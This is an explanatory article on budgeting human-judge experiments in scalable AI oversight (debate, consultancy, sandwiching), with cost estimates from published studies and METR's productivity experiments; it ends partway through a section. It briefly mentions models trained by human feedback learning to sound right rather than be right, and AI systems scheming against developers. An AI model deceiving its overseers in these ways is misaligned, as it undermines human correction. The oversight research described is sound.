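# The cost of human judgments in AI oversight experiments, and how to budget for them

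## What is an oversight experiment, and why does its budget matter?

An oversight experiment studies how accurately people, called judges, assess an AI system's answers when they follow a given procedure or have a given form of help. These experiments grew out of the way developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like those that scored well. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they cannot, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the model learns to sound right whether or not it is right.

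Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. On some tasks, people and models already perform about equally well. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested both on 3,957 safety-related questions. Committees of three unassisted people got 62.5% right, and one of the AI models got 65.3%. The scores are close partly because the researchers picked questions that both people and models often get wrong. Still, the people were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, so human judgment could add something.

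Researchers have proposed several procedures to help judges. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production. Our knowledge of these procedures comes from experiments.

### Questions with known answers

Supervision is hard to test because if nobody can check an answer, nobody can tell whether the judge was right to accept it. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then test whether they can help the weaker group reach the stronger group's verdicts. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes this as lifting non-experts to the level of experts, rather than lifting people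 to a superhuman level that nobody could measure.

Cotra's example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on enough medical text that it could probably advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit would, but nothing guaranteed that it would give its best advice. Bowman and colleagues turned this into a test of whether people without medical training can get reliably good advice from such a model without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. Clinicians evaluate the result only at the end. The laypeople are in the position that everyone may be in with a more capable model, except that the clinicians can catch their mistakes before they cause harm.

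Most of the studies discussed here leave out the experts. In the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues marked their participants against an existing answer key. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also used a key in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and replaced the human judges with weaker AI models to save money and time. Researchers can also create the knowledge gap artificially by asking about a text that the judge has not read.

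Using questions with known answers makes an experiment less realistic. Cotra conceded that sandwiching stops being possible once a model beats every human at a task. She argued that a method that had worked across many subjects and levels of human ability would have no particular reason to fail just past the best human. That is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation. Some questions also lack known answers well before models reach that point. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of a judge who must decide how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Experts can disagree about such questions, and there is no answer key to settle them.

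### One question, from first guess to verdict

In a debate, two debaters defend opposing answers before a judge, who then chooses between them. The debaters may be copies of one AI model, or people standing in for future models. Irving and colleagues proposed the procedure in 2018. They reasoned that each debater would expose the other's false claims, so the honest debater would win as long as lies are easier to refute than to sustain.

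For example, Michael and colleagues published the transcript of a debate about "The Cool War", a science fiction story with a Russian spy named Pashkov. The question was why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Both debaters were human and had read the story. The judge had not read it, and saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted.

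The judge began at 50% for each answer. Debater A opened with a report that two Cuban agents were arrested and their weapons discovered, and with the Cubans' complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge thought A's evidence had not mentioned weapons, lowered A to 30%, and asked A to show that the fat little Russian was Pashkov.

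In the next round, A pointed out that the quotation did mention weapons, and quoted a line where Pashkov calls himself short and fat. The judge admitted the mistake ("not sure where I was mentally last week") and moved to 60% for A, but wanted to see the framing itself. A then quoted Pashkov leaving an invoice he had taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. B finally quoted the sale passage the judge had been requesting, in which Pashkov pockets that same invoice. The judge ended the debate at 99% for A, the correct side.

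The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. When Michael and colleagues ran the Pashkov question this way, the consultant was assigned the wrong answer, B. Over eleven turns, the judge asked for quotations, the first and last lines of the story, and even the evidence that someone arguing the other side would use. The consultant mentioned the arrests but dismissed them as unconvincing, and never mentioned the planted invoice. The judge ended up assigning B a 60% probability. Michael and colleagues hand-picked these transcripts, so the contrast illustrates the two procedures but isn't evidence of which works better on average.

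In ordinary consultancy, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it will score 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chose, and a judge who always agrees can score quite well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used questions that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, so a participant could score about 75% just by agreeing with it. They trace the term "open consultancy" to Roger (2024), whose version also trained the consultant to be convincing. Even without that training, they write, open consultancy is hard to beat reliably. The choice of comparison therefore affects an experiment's cost, because a new procedure has less room to improve on open consultancy than on ordinary consultancy, and a smaller improvement takes more data to detect.

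### What one judgment is, and who gets paid for it

A judgment is one judge's decision on one question under one condition, meaning the procedure or form of help being tested. The Pashkov debate produced one judgment. It took three rounds of argument from two people who had read a whole story, plus four entries from the judge, and it seems to have stretched over days, since the judge mentioned "last week".

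The judges are the most visible expense. Michael and colleagues paid theirs by the hour, regardless of score. They also hired members of New York University's debate team as debaters. Using AI debaters avoids those extra wages. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model write all the debates in advance. Their judges, recruited through the online platform Prolific, picked an answer, read a debate and picked again.

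Somebody must also write the questions and make sure they are hard. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions by hand. Michael and colleagues took theirs from QuALITY, a public collection of reading-comprehension questions, so an earlier project had already organised much of the labour. They used only questions that most of five readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the story, and that every reader without a time limit got right.

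The last group is the experts, or other careful readers, who check the answer key. Their work is easy to leave out of a budget because researchers who reuse a public key don't pay for it. But a faulty key can still mark a judge wrong for a correct answer. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets with at least 90% accurate labels, backed by experts or a curated key. Even after the QuALITY filtering, the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, who knew the stories, rated the official answer as a toss-up 10% of the time and as worse than that another 3% of the time.

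### What chance does to a small sample

Suppose eight of ten judges answer correctly after following debates, and six of ten others answer correctly after hearing a consultant. The difference between 80% and 60% may be due to chance rather than debate, because other judges or other questions would have produced somewhat different counts. This variation is called sampling error, and it is very large in small samples. By the usual 95% standard, eight out of ten is compatible with any true accuracy from about 44% to 97%, and six out of ten with any from 26% to 88%.

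Suppose the two procedures are equally good, and every judge has a 70% chance of being right under either. Two groups of ten judges would still differ by two or more correct answers in 46% of experiments. With 100 judges in each group, scores of 80 and 60 would be the same percentages as 8 and 6 out of 10, but chance alone would produce a gap of at least 20 correct answers in fewer than one in 300 experiments.

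Tests of statistical significance apply a threshold to this reasoning. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the procedures made no difference. Most researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, with p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests. That gain is significant, though the judges started out worse than a coin toss. Among participants who read a debate before discussing it in a group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, with a corrected p of 0.118. An 11-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, but these data can't establish whether it was real or due to luck.

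Carro and colleagues also tested judges on a related question that the debate had not covered. Final accuracy was within a point of the accuracy on the debated question, and they take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the uncertainty around that difference ran from 15 points one way to 13 points the other, so the benefit could have vanished.

Power is the probability that a study will yield a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If true accuracy is 80% with debate and 60% with consultancy, which is a large difference, a standard test with ten judgments under each procedure would detect it about 6% of the time. At that sample size, only a gap of at least five correct answers, or 50 percentage points, can reach significance, so any significant improvement would greatly overstate the true 20-point difference. With 100 judgments under each procedure, power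 passes 80%, the conventional target. These figures assume that every judgment is independent of the others, and judgments that share a judge or a question provide less information.

Researchers can calculate a study's statistical power before they spend anything, but the result depends on the comparison they plan to make. Recchia and colleagues planned to compare participants' accuracy with a fixed benchmark, the accuracy of the model alone, and calculated that 192 participants would give them 85% power to detect a small effect. Carro and colleagues planned to compare ten groups of 20, and calculated that they needed those 200 participants for 80% power to detect only a medium-sized effect. The number of participants in a study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many groups they were meant to be divided into.

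A study's budget matters because the price of a judgment and the time it takes determine how many judgments the study can collect. That number determines how small a difference the study can detect and what conclusions it can support. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges but only 507 by people. Even a large human study can be limited by its budget. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people to test two forms of AI assistance, one built on Anthropic's Sonnet and the other on Google's Gemini. They could not afford to test both forms with both models, so where the results differ, they cannot tell whether the method or the model caused the difference.

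## What goes into the cost of one judgment?

The simplest estimate multiplies a judge's hourly pay by the time one judgment takes. A judge who earns $20 an hour and needs six minutes per question costs $2 per judgment. The real cost is higher, because researchers also pay people to learn the task, pay for judgments they later discard, and pay for whatever the judges read. A fuller formula is:

cost per usable judgment = (N × w × m / 60 + T + B + F + M + A) / K

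N is the number of judgments the researchers collect, w is the hourly pay, and m is the minutes each judgment takes. The other costs are recruitment and training (T), bonuses (B), participant platform fees (F), material such as written arguments (M), and AI model use (A). K is the number of judgments that remain after exclusions.

The formula leaves out the researchers' own time, which can be considerable. Michael and colleagues took almost a year to go from their first pilots to their final results, and six of their 19 debaters and judges were members of the research team.

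### Paid time without judgments

In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, each participant questioned an OpenAI model about four problems with two possible answers each, then decided which answers were right. The researchers paid each participant £18.16. With 192 participants, that comes to £4.54 per judgment, or £3,487 for all 768 judgments, before fees.

Participants spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial, 29 minutes on the questions and 18 minutes on tests of numeracy and reasoning afterwards. These medians add up to about 65 minutes, so the pay was roughly £16.80 an hour, and only 45% of the paid time produced judgments. By this estimate, each question cost about £2.03 for seven minutes of judging and another £2.51 for the tutorial and tests.

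This suggests two ways to save money. With eight questions per person instead of four, at the same hourly pay, a session would last about 94 minutes and a judgment would cost about £3.28. But people may tire in a longer session, and eight judgments from one person provide less information than one each from eight people. Keeping four questions and dropping the later tests would also have cut the cost to about £3.28. The test scores turned out to be of little use, since even numeracy, which had the strongest correlation with accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.25.

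Platforms also charge a fee, usually a percentage of what participants earn. If a platform charged 30%, the £4.54 would become £5.90. The fee applies to pay for the tutorial and the tests, which produce no judgments, as well as to pay for the judging.

### Judgments that drop out

Recchia and colleagues excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong, and recruited replacements. If researchers have to pay the people they exclude, excluding 10% of judgments raises the cost of each remaining judgment by 11%, excluding 20% raises it by 25%, and excluding half doubles it.

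Bowman and colleagues' experiment is an example of the 20% case. They hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, which paid at least $20 an hour. Five people worked on each of two tasks, answering 100 questions with an AI assistant and another 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group, so they paid for 2,000 judgments and used 1,600.

The two excluded people scored too high without help to be suitable for a sandwiching experiment. One scored 84% on exam questions, while the other four people averaged 57%. The other scored 89% on questions about long stories, compared with an average of 49%. The unassisted questions came last, so these scores became known only after the two had done most of the work. A short unassisted test at the start might have identified them earlier.

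Participants had at most five minutes for each story question. Five minutes at $20 an hour costs $1.67, and the exclusions raise that to $2.08. This estimate combines the lowest possible pay with the longest possible time, and it leaves out whatever Surge charged for recruiting and managing people. The exam questions had no time limit, and participants exchanged an average of 10.9 messages with the assistant on them, compared with 6.3 on the story questions. If they worked at the same pace, they needed up to nine minutes per exam question, and a usable judgment with the assistant cost about $3.60.

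People often finish well before a time limit, so a budget based on the limit can be too high. In a pilot for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges could look at a story for up to five minutes, and the better half of them took a median of 117 seconds. But they had already spent about two minutes on written arguments about the question, so the whole sequence took them around four minutes.

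### The first judgment and the next one

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, spent much more on preparing their judges. The judges followed either a debate between two AI models or a consultancy with one, then answered questions about stories they hadn't read. The researchers recruited 30 workers through the annotation platform Pareto and paid them $35 an hour, including for training.

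Each worker first answered 24 practice questions and saw the correct answers afterwards, then answered 24 harder questions without feedback. The researchers kept 21 workers based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their decisions. Those 21 also spent one or two paid hours on a game that teaches people to state their confidence accurately, which cost between $735 and $1,470 in total.

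Khan and colleagues report over 1,000 hours of judging and 6,476 judgments. That is about 9.3 minutes and $5.40 per judgment, and at least $35,000 in total. If the 1,000 hours exclude the practice and selection questions, the estimate rises to about 12 minutes and $7 per judgment. Either estimate is plausible, since a judge read up to 900 words and then wrote an explanation. In the interactive versions, the judge could also question the AI models between rounds, and the models took 30 to 60 seconds to write each new round. With two such waits per session, the researchers paid for one to two minutes of waiting.

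The nine workers who weren't selected cost about $2,300, at $5.40 per judgment. Getting the procedure to work cost much more. Over five weeks, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments with 2,362 judgments to test different prompts, debater models and argument lengths. If the whole $35,000 is divided among only the 953 judgments in the final test, each one cost about $37.

At $5.40 per judgment, a team that already has trained judges and a working procedure could collect another 100 judgments for about $540. A team starting from nothing has to pay for training and false starts first, and should expect an average closer to $37 per judgment if its final test is equally small. Multiplying a published hourly rate by the size of a final test would therefore badly underestimate the cost of a similar study.

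### Bonuses make the bill uncertain

Some researchers pay more for correct judgments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A judge had 90 seconds to look at a story, along with any arguments and quotations the condition provided. The researchers paid $0.15 per judgment, plus $0.40 if it was correct, and kept the base pay low to discourage guessing.

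A judge who is right 65% of the time earns an average of $0.41 per judgment under this scheme, or $16.40 an hour if each judgment takes 90 seconds. At 80% accuracy, the average is $0.47. Judgments cost more when a procedure works better, so the researchers can't know the total until they have the results. Cautious researchers would budget $0.55 per judgment, enough to cover every answer being correct.

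Bonuses made a bigger difference in the second study by Recchia and colleagues. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with around 20 minutes of online research per question. Base pay was $17.50 per question, or $840 per person. The first 67 people could earn another $100 by summarising their reasoning, so each of their judgments cost between $17.50 and $19.58.

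The researchers were dissatisfied with these incentives and changed them for the remaining 39 people. This second wave received an extra $20 for reading the instructions and $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. They got about three quarters of the answers right, so they would have earned around $500 each in bonuses. That raises the estimated cost to about $28 per judgment.

Participant pay for the 5,088 judgments in the main experiment comes to an estimated $109,000 to $116,000. The first study had cost £3,487. The second produced between six and seven times as many judgments, each took almost three times as long, and the pay per minute was much higher. These totals leave out fees, the experts who helped to write and check the questions, and the trial task that people had to complete to be hired.

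A bonus can also cost nothing. In the first study, Recchia and colleagues offered £6 to each participant whose conversations raised an AI model's accuracy from 75% to at least 85% when the model imitated them. They had to be ready to pay up to £1,152. Nobody qualified, although imitating one participant raised the model's accuracy to 84.9%.

### The price of an argument

In the single-turn study, the arguments cost more than the judging. Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, in up to 500 characters with one to three quotations from the story. The writers earned an average of $21.04 an hour, including bonuses for arguments that persuaded judges.

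The price per argument depends on how long the work took. Bowman and colleagues say that reading one of these stories takes 15 to 30 minutes, which costs $5.26 to $10.52 at the writers' rate. A writer covered an average of 13.3 questions per story, so the reading adds $0.40 to $0.79 per argument. If we assume that writing an argument and finding the quotations took ten minutes, that adds $3.51. An argument then costs about $4, and a pair about $8.

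Three judges read each pair of arguments in the main experiment, so the arguments added around $2.70 to the cost of each judgment, on top of $0.41 for the judge. By this estimate, the 2,944 arguments that Parrish and colleagues released would have cost around $12,000 to write. Having three judges answer each of the 1,472 questions under each of three conditions would have cost about $5,400.

Finding good writers also costs money. Parrish and colleagues paid 24 applicants $36 each to complete a qualification task, which added $864. The writers' bonuses required extra judgments, because they depended on which arguments were persuasive. The researchers collected these judgments from a separate pool, with five judges per question, and left them out of the main results.

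For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues saved the cost of the first round by reusing the existing arguments, and paid new writers about $20 an hour to rebut them. Each story came with 10 to 14 questions, so the writer's reading time cost $0.36 to $1 per rebuttal, instead of the $5 to $10 it would have cost with one question per story. Selecting writers was again a large job, because 14 applicants wrote 15 trial rebuttals each and two people graded every one.

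The cost of reading can be spread over only so many questions, because a judge who has seen one debate about a story already knows part of the plot. Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story. Khan and colleagues had the same rule, which together with their other filters left them with only 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. A writer can cover a dozen questions about one story, but a dozen different judges are needed if each is to come to the story fresh.

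### Human debaters and AI debaters

Several judges can read the same arguments if they are written in advance. In a live debate, where the judge asks questions between rounds, the debaters' work normally produces one judgment. Michael and colleagues' human debates averaged 2.7 rounds.

To estimate the cost roughly, suppose everyone earns $20 an hour and a debater takes ten minutes to write a speech. Suppose also that the judge takes five minutes to read the question and give a first estimate, then another five to read and respond to each round. Everyone also filled in a feedback form afterwards, which might take five minutes. Both debaters had to read the story, but there were almost three human debates per story, so reading adds only about 16 minutes per debate for the two debaters combined.

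| Work in one human debate | Estimated minutes | Estimated cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two debaters read the story (a share of the time) | 16 | $5 |
| Debaters write their speeches | 54 | $18 |
| Judge reads and responds | 19 | $6 |
| Three people fill in the feedback form | 15 | $5 |
| Total, before rounding | 103 | $34 |

About $8 of the $34 pays for the judge, including the feedback form, so using debaters makes the session more than four times as expensive. The total depends heavily on how fast the debaters write. It is about $25 if a speech takes five minutes and about $43 if it takes 15. At $34 each, the 154 human debates would have cost around $5,300, not counting training, feedback meetings or the discarded pilots.

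Consultancy is probably not much cheaper than debate, even though it needs only one person to argue. The human consultancies lasted an average of 4.0 rounds, and the consultant could write twice as much per round as a single debater. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average amount of text per round gives about 4,000 characters from one consultant, compared with about 3,600 from the two debaters together. If people write at the same speed in both, removing a debater saves some reading time but no writing time. The judge also has more rounds to follow.

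AI debaters remove most of this expense. Michael and colleagues also ran debates between two copies of GPT-4, with human judges. These debates were longer, averaging 3.8 rounds, partly because the model kept repeating itself. In total, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate. Under the same assumptions, the judge would need 29 minutes instead of 23 or 24, and the human labour would cost about $10 instead of $34.

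The AI costs little by comparison. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The stories averaged 6,300 tokens, and a debater has to process the whole story for each speech, so a debate uses at least 48,000 tokens. Michael and colleagues also put example debates and their stories into the instructions, which could bring each speech up to the model's limit of 32,000 tokens and the whole debate to about 240,000. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a debate would cost between $0.50 and $2.40.

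Researchers can easily multiply that bill by trying to get better arguments. For their final test, Khan and colleagues chose the most persuasive of 16 candidates for every argument. They generated 48 candidates each time because some broke the word limit. A debate with two debaters and three rounds contains six arguments, so the model wrote 288 candidates for each debate. Another model then rated the candidates.

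AI debaters were cheap enough for Khan and colleagues to give each judge a fresh transcript, even when two judges received the same question under the same procedure. Parrish and colleagues used human writers and had three judges share each pair of arguments. Fresh transcripts prevent one unusually bad argument from misleading several judges. But a study that uses AI debaters measures how well people judge the arguments of that particular model.

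### What the studies paid

The cheapest judgments in these studies cost $0.41 each, while the basic pay in Recchia and colleagues' second study was $17.50 per judgment, about 43 times as much. Most of that difference is due to time. The $17.50 judgments took 20 minutes, about 13 times as long as the 90 seconds for the cheapest ones, while the pay per minute was only about three times as high. Someone planning a study can therefore learn more about its cost by timing a few people on the real task than by comparing hourly rates.

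The table gives pay in the original currencies, without adjusting for inflation, and excludes platform fees. Figures marked "Est." are estimates. The others are published or follow from published figures by simple arithmetic.

| Study and task | Pay | Minutes per judgment | Cost per usable judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn debate | $0.15, plus $0.40 if correct | Up to 1.5 with the story | $0.41 at 65% accuracy; about $3 with the written arguments (est.) |
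| Bowman and colleagues, story questions | At least $20 an hour | Up to 5 | $2.08 (est.) |
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions with AI help | At least $20 an hour | Up to 9 (est.) | $3.60 (est.) |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | £18.16 for four questions | 7, plus 9 for the tutorial and tests | £4.54 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debates and consultancies | $35 an hour | 9 to 12 (est.) | $5.40 to $7 for judging alone; $37 if the final test bears all the costs (est.) |
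| Recchia and colleagues, second study, first wave | $17.50 per question, plus up to $100 per person | About 20 | $17.50 to $19.58 |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study, second wave | $17.50 per question, plus $20 per person and $15 per correct answer | About 20 | $28 (est.) |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debate | $20 an hour (est.) | 29 (est.) | $10, plus AI usage (est.) |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | $20 an hour (est.) | 103 across three people (est.) | $34 (est.) |

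## What do experts charge, and what changes when a study pays less?

Khan and colleagues paid their judges $35 an hour to assess arguments about stories. Specialists usually cost more. In the United States, researchers and recruiters commonly offered programmers, doctors, lawyers and scientists between $50 and $200 an hour in 2025 and 2026 to evaluate AI or do similar work. At $150 an hour, a 20-minute judgment costs $50 before any fees.

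### What specialists earned

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, pays programmers to attempt tasks so it can compare them with AI models. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a recruitment notice, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives base pay of $50 to $100 an hour for this work, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for success and speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid a flat $150 an hour for a different METR experiment. METR also assumed $150 an hour when it estimated the cost of skilled machine-learning work, according to The Decoder.

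*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) valued clinicians' time at $100 an hour for the 20 who wrote criteria for scoring AI-written medical notes. Short sessions can cost more per hour. In *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, gadallon found a listing that offered US doctors and physician assistants $200 an hour for a 30-to-45-minute survey, or $100 to $150 per participant. Biology PhDs with laboratory experience could get $60 to $80 an hour.

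Those listings came from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI models. Fortune (2026) reports an average rate of $86 an hour from Mercor's website, and another page on the site puts it above $95. The *Business Domain Expert* listing resembles an oversight experiment. Mercor offered 25 specialists $60 to $80 an hour to do a work task themselves and then rank five AI attempts at it.

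The highest advertised rates are a poor guide to a budget. The $400 rate in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) comes from an offer to civil rights attorneys. Typical rates are much lower in *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board that counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. The median for law roles was $141 on the best-paying platform and $20 on the worst-paying. Some of that gap arises because the platforms hire in different countries. But among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform still typically offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same broad kind of work. These rates are offers, and some may not have attracted anyone suitable.

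Rates outside the United States can be far lower. In South Korea, *KoBLEX* (2025) paid legal experts about $30 an hour, four times the minimum wage. In China, *ProMedical* (2026) paid doctors with at least five years' experience $4 for an assessment that took about half an hour. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) paid Japanese doctors about 860,000 yen for roughly 80 hours of writing and reviewing test cases. *BanTMedQA* (2026) paid doctors in Bangladesh 300 taka an hour for rating answers and 400 to 600 for writing them.

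| Specialists | Hourly rate | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Open-source developers | $150 | Paid | Becker and colleagues |
| Programmers attempting test tasks | $50–100, plus $25–150 in bonuses | Paid | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Clinicians, US company | $100 | Used to estimate cost | Shah and colleagues |
| Doctors and nurses, various countries | $37–180 | Advertised, platform medians | AITraining.jobs |
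| Lawyers, various countries | $20–141 | Advertised, platform medians | AITraining.jobs |
| Software specialists, various countries | $30–110 | Advertised, platform medians | AITraining.jobs |
| Biology PhDs | $60–80 | Advertised | gadallon |
| Doctors, Japan | about $70 (at 150 yen to the dollar) | Paid | *JHealthBench-L* |
| Legal experts, South Korea | about $30 | Paid | *KoBLEX* |
| Doctors, China | about $8 | Paid | *ProMedical* |
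| Doctors, Bangladesh | about $2.50–5 (at 120 taka to the dollar) | Paid | *BanTMedQA* |

### Why the rates differ

Specialists compare an offer with what they could earn elsewhere. *BanTMedQA* reports that the doctors who worked on its dataset averaged 360 to 450 taka an hour, compared with the equivalent of about 346 for a newly hired government doctor in Bangladesh. That was good pay by local standards, but it would attract almost no doctors in the United States. Researchers can save a great deal by recruiting in a cheaper country if the questions concern general medicine, but perhaps not if they concern American law or hospital practice.

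Some specialists are also scarce. Becker and colleagues wanted developers with long experience of a particular large software project. They selected about 20 of the 51 people who filled in their survey, and 16 took part. If a question depends on the standards of one software project, only its regular contributors may be able to answer it, and offering a higher rate won't increase their number.

AI companies hire the same experts on a much larger scale. According to Fortune, Mercor's experts receive about $2 million a day, which pays for around 23,000 hours at $86 an hour. The 5,088 judgments in Recchia and colleagues' second study took about 1,700 hours, or 7% of that daily total. Researchers are too small a part of this market to influence the price.

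A study that pays less may be able to offer more secure work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI models, describes a writer whose project on Mercor stopped two days after she joined and was then cancelled. A study that guarantees a fixed number of hours might attract someone like her at a somewhat lower rate.

### What the expert receives and what the study pays

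Mercor's listings give the expert's pay, but the client also pays the intermediary's fee. A percentage fee can be calculated in two ways. Suppose an expert receives $95 an hour and the fee is 30%, a figure used here only as an example. If the intermediary adds 30% to the expert's pay, the client pays $123.50 an hour. If the intermediary keeps 30% of the total bill, the client pays about $136. Researchers should ask for a quote that states both the expert's pay and the total bill.

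The fee pays for recruitment and vetting. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor staffed a test of AI models on professional work. Candidates had a 30- to 45-minute interview, and the promising ones then took a paid assessment of one to two hours. At $95 an hour, the assessment alone would cost $95 to $190 per candidate. If half of those assessed failed, that would come to $190 to $380 for each expert who passed.

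Researchers who recruit directly avoid the fee but do this work themselves. Becker and colleagues gave each developer a 30-minute training call, usually one to four 15-minute check-in calls, and an exit interview of 30 minutes to an hour. For 16 developers, that comes to 20 to 40 hours of staff time, not counting the time spent finding the developers and reviewing their recordings.

### METR's pay cut

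METR ran two similar experiments at very different rates of pay. Developers wrote software with or without AI, and the researchers compared how long it took. The experiments measured productivity and did not test whether a judge could tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones. They are still useful evidence about what happens when researchers pay specialists less.

In the first, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed AI on some tasks and banned it on others. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

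Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

The 246 tasks took about 490 hours, so at $150 an hour they cost an estimated $74,000, or $300 per task. Calls, surveys and task lists took up to five more hours per developer, adding at most $12,000. The researchers paid no bonuses for finished tasks because bonuses might have led developers to split their tasks into smaller pieces or work less carefully. This risk is lower in an oversight experiment with fixed questions, since judges can't split the questions and researchers can tie the bonus to correct answers.

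Domenic, one of the participants, spent 31.25 hours on 19 tasks over about a month of weekends and earned almost $4,700. The work also cleared a backlog on jsdom, which Domenic maintains. Judges in an oversight experiment get no such benefit from answering a researcher's questions, so they may be less enthusiastic about working for $150 an hour than these developers were.

METR (2026) cut the pay to $50 an hour for its second experiment, which began in August 2025. It recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first experiment, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. If these tasks also averaged two hours, 800 of them would have cost about $80,000, and METR would have got more than three times as many tasks as in the first experiment for roughly the same money.

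But METR considers the results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part or dropped out. Among those who stayed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The experiment lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason and that the lower pay probably contributed.

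Lower pay could make developers less willing to do tasks that take much longer without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If that developer could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, spending the extra 18 hours on the experiment would mean giving up $1,800 to earn $900 at the lower rate of $50 an hour, or $2,700 at the original $150. But we can't tell from the two experiments how much of the selection was due to pay, because the AI tools, developers and projects also changed. To measure the effect of pay, METR would have had to randomly assign different rates to similar developers at the same time.

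The newly recruited developers finished tasks 4% faster with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 15% faster to 9% slower. This interval is 24 percentage points wide, compared with 37 in the first experiment. The cheaper experiment gave a more precise estimate, but only for the developers and tasks that remained. More tasks of the same kind would have narrowed the interval further, but the estimate would still have excluded the missing tasks.

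TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the missing developers and tasks could matter. The full dataset shows a speedup of about 6%. When TFD assumed that half the developers and tasks were missing, and that AI would have helped these much more than usual, the speedup rose to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup, so 20% is not a best guess, but it shows that selection could shift the estimate by more than the effect METR measured.

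Random assignment didn't solve the problem, because it balanced only the tasks that developers submitted. Even those tasks became harder to compare, because some developers didn't finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

An oversight experiment could have the same problem if it asks doctors or programmers to judge some answers without the AI tools they normally use. Lower pay would make it easier for them to refuse. Researchers short of money may do better to shorten the sessions than to cut the rate. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Researchers should also record how many people decline and why, because those people won't appear in the final dataset.

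### Can cheaper raters replace experts?

Hiring more people at a lower rate works only if they judge the same thing experts do. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested this with SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries produced by 16 summarisation systems from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

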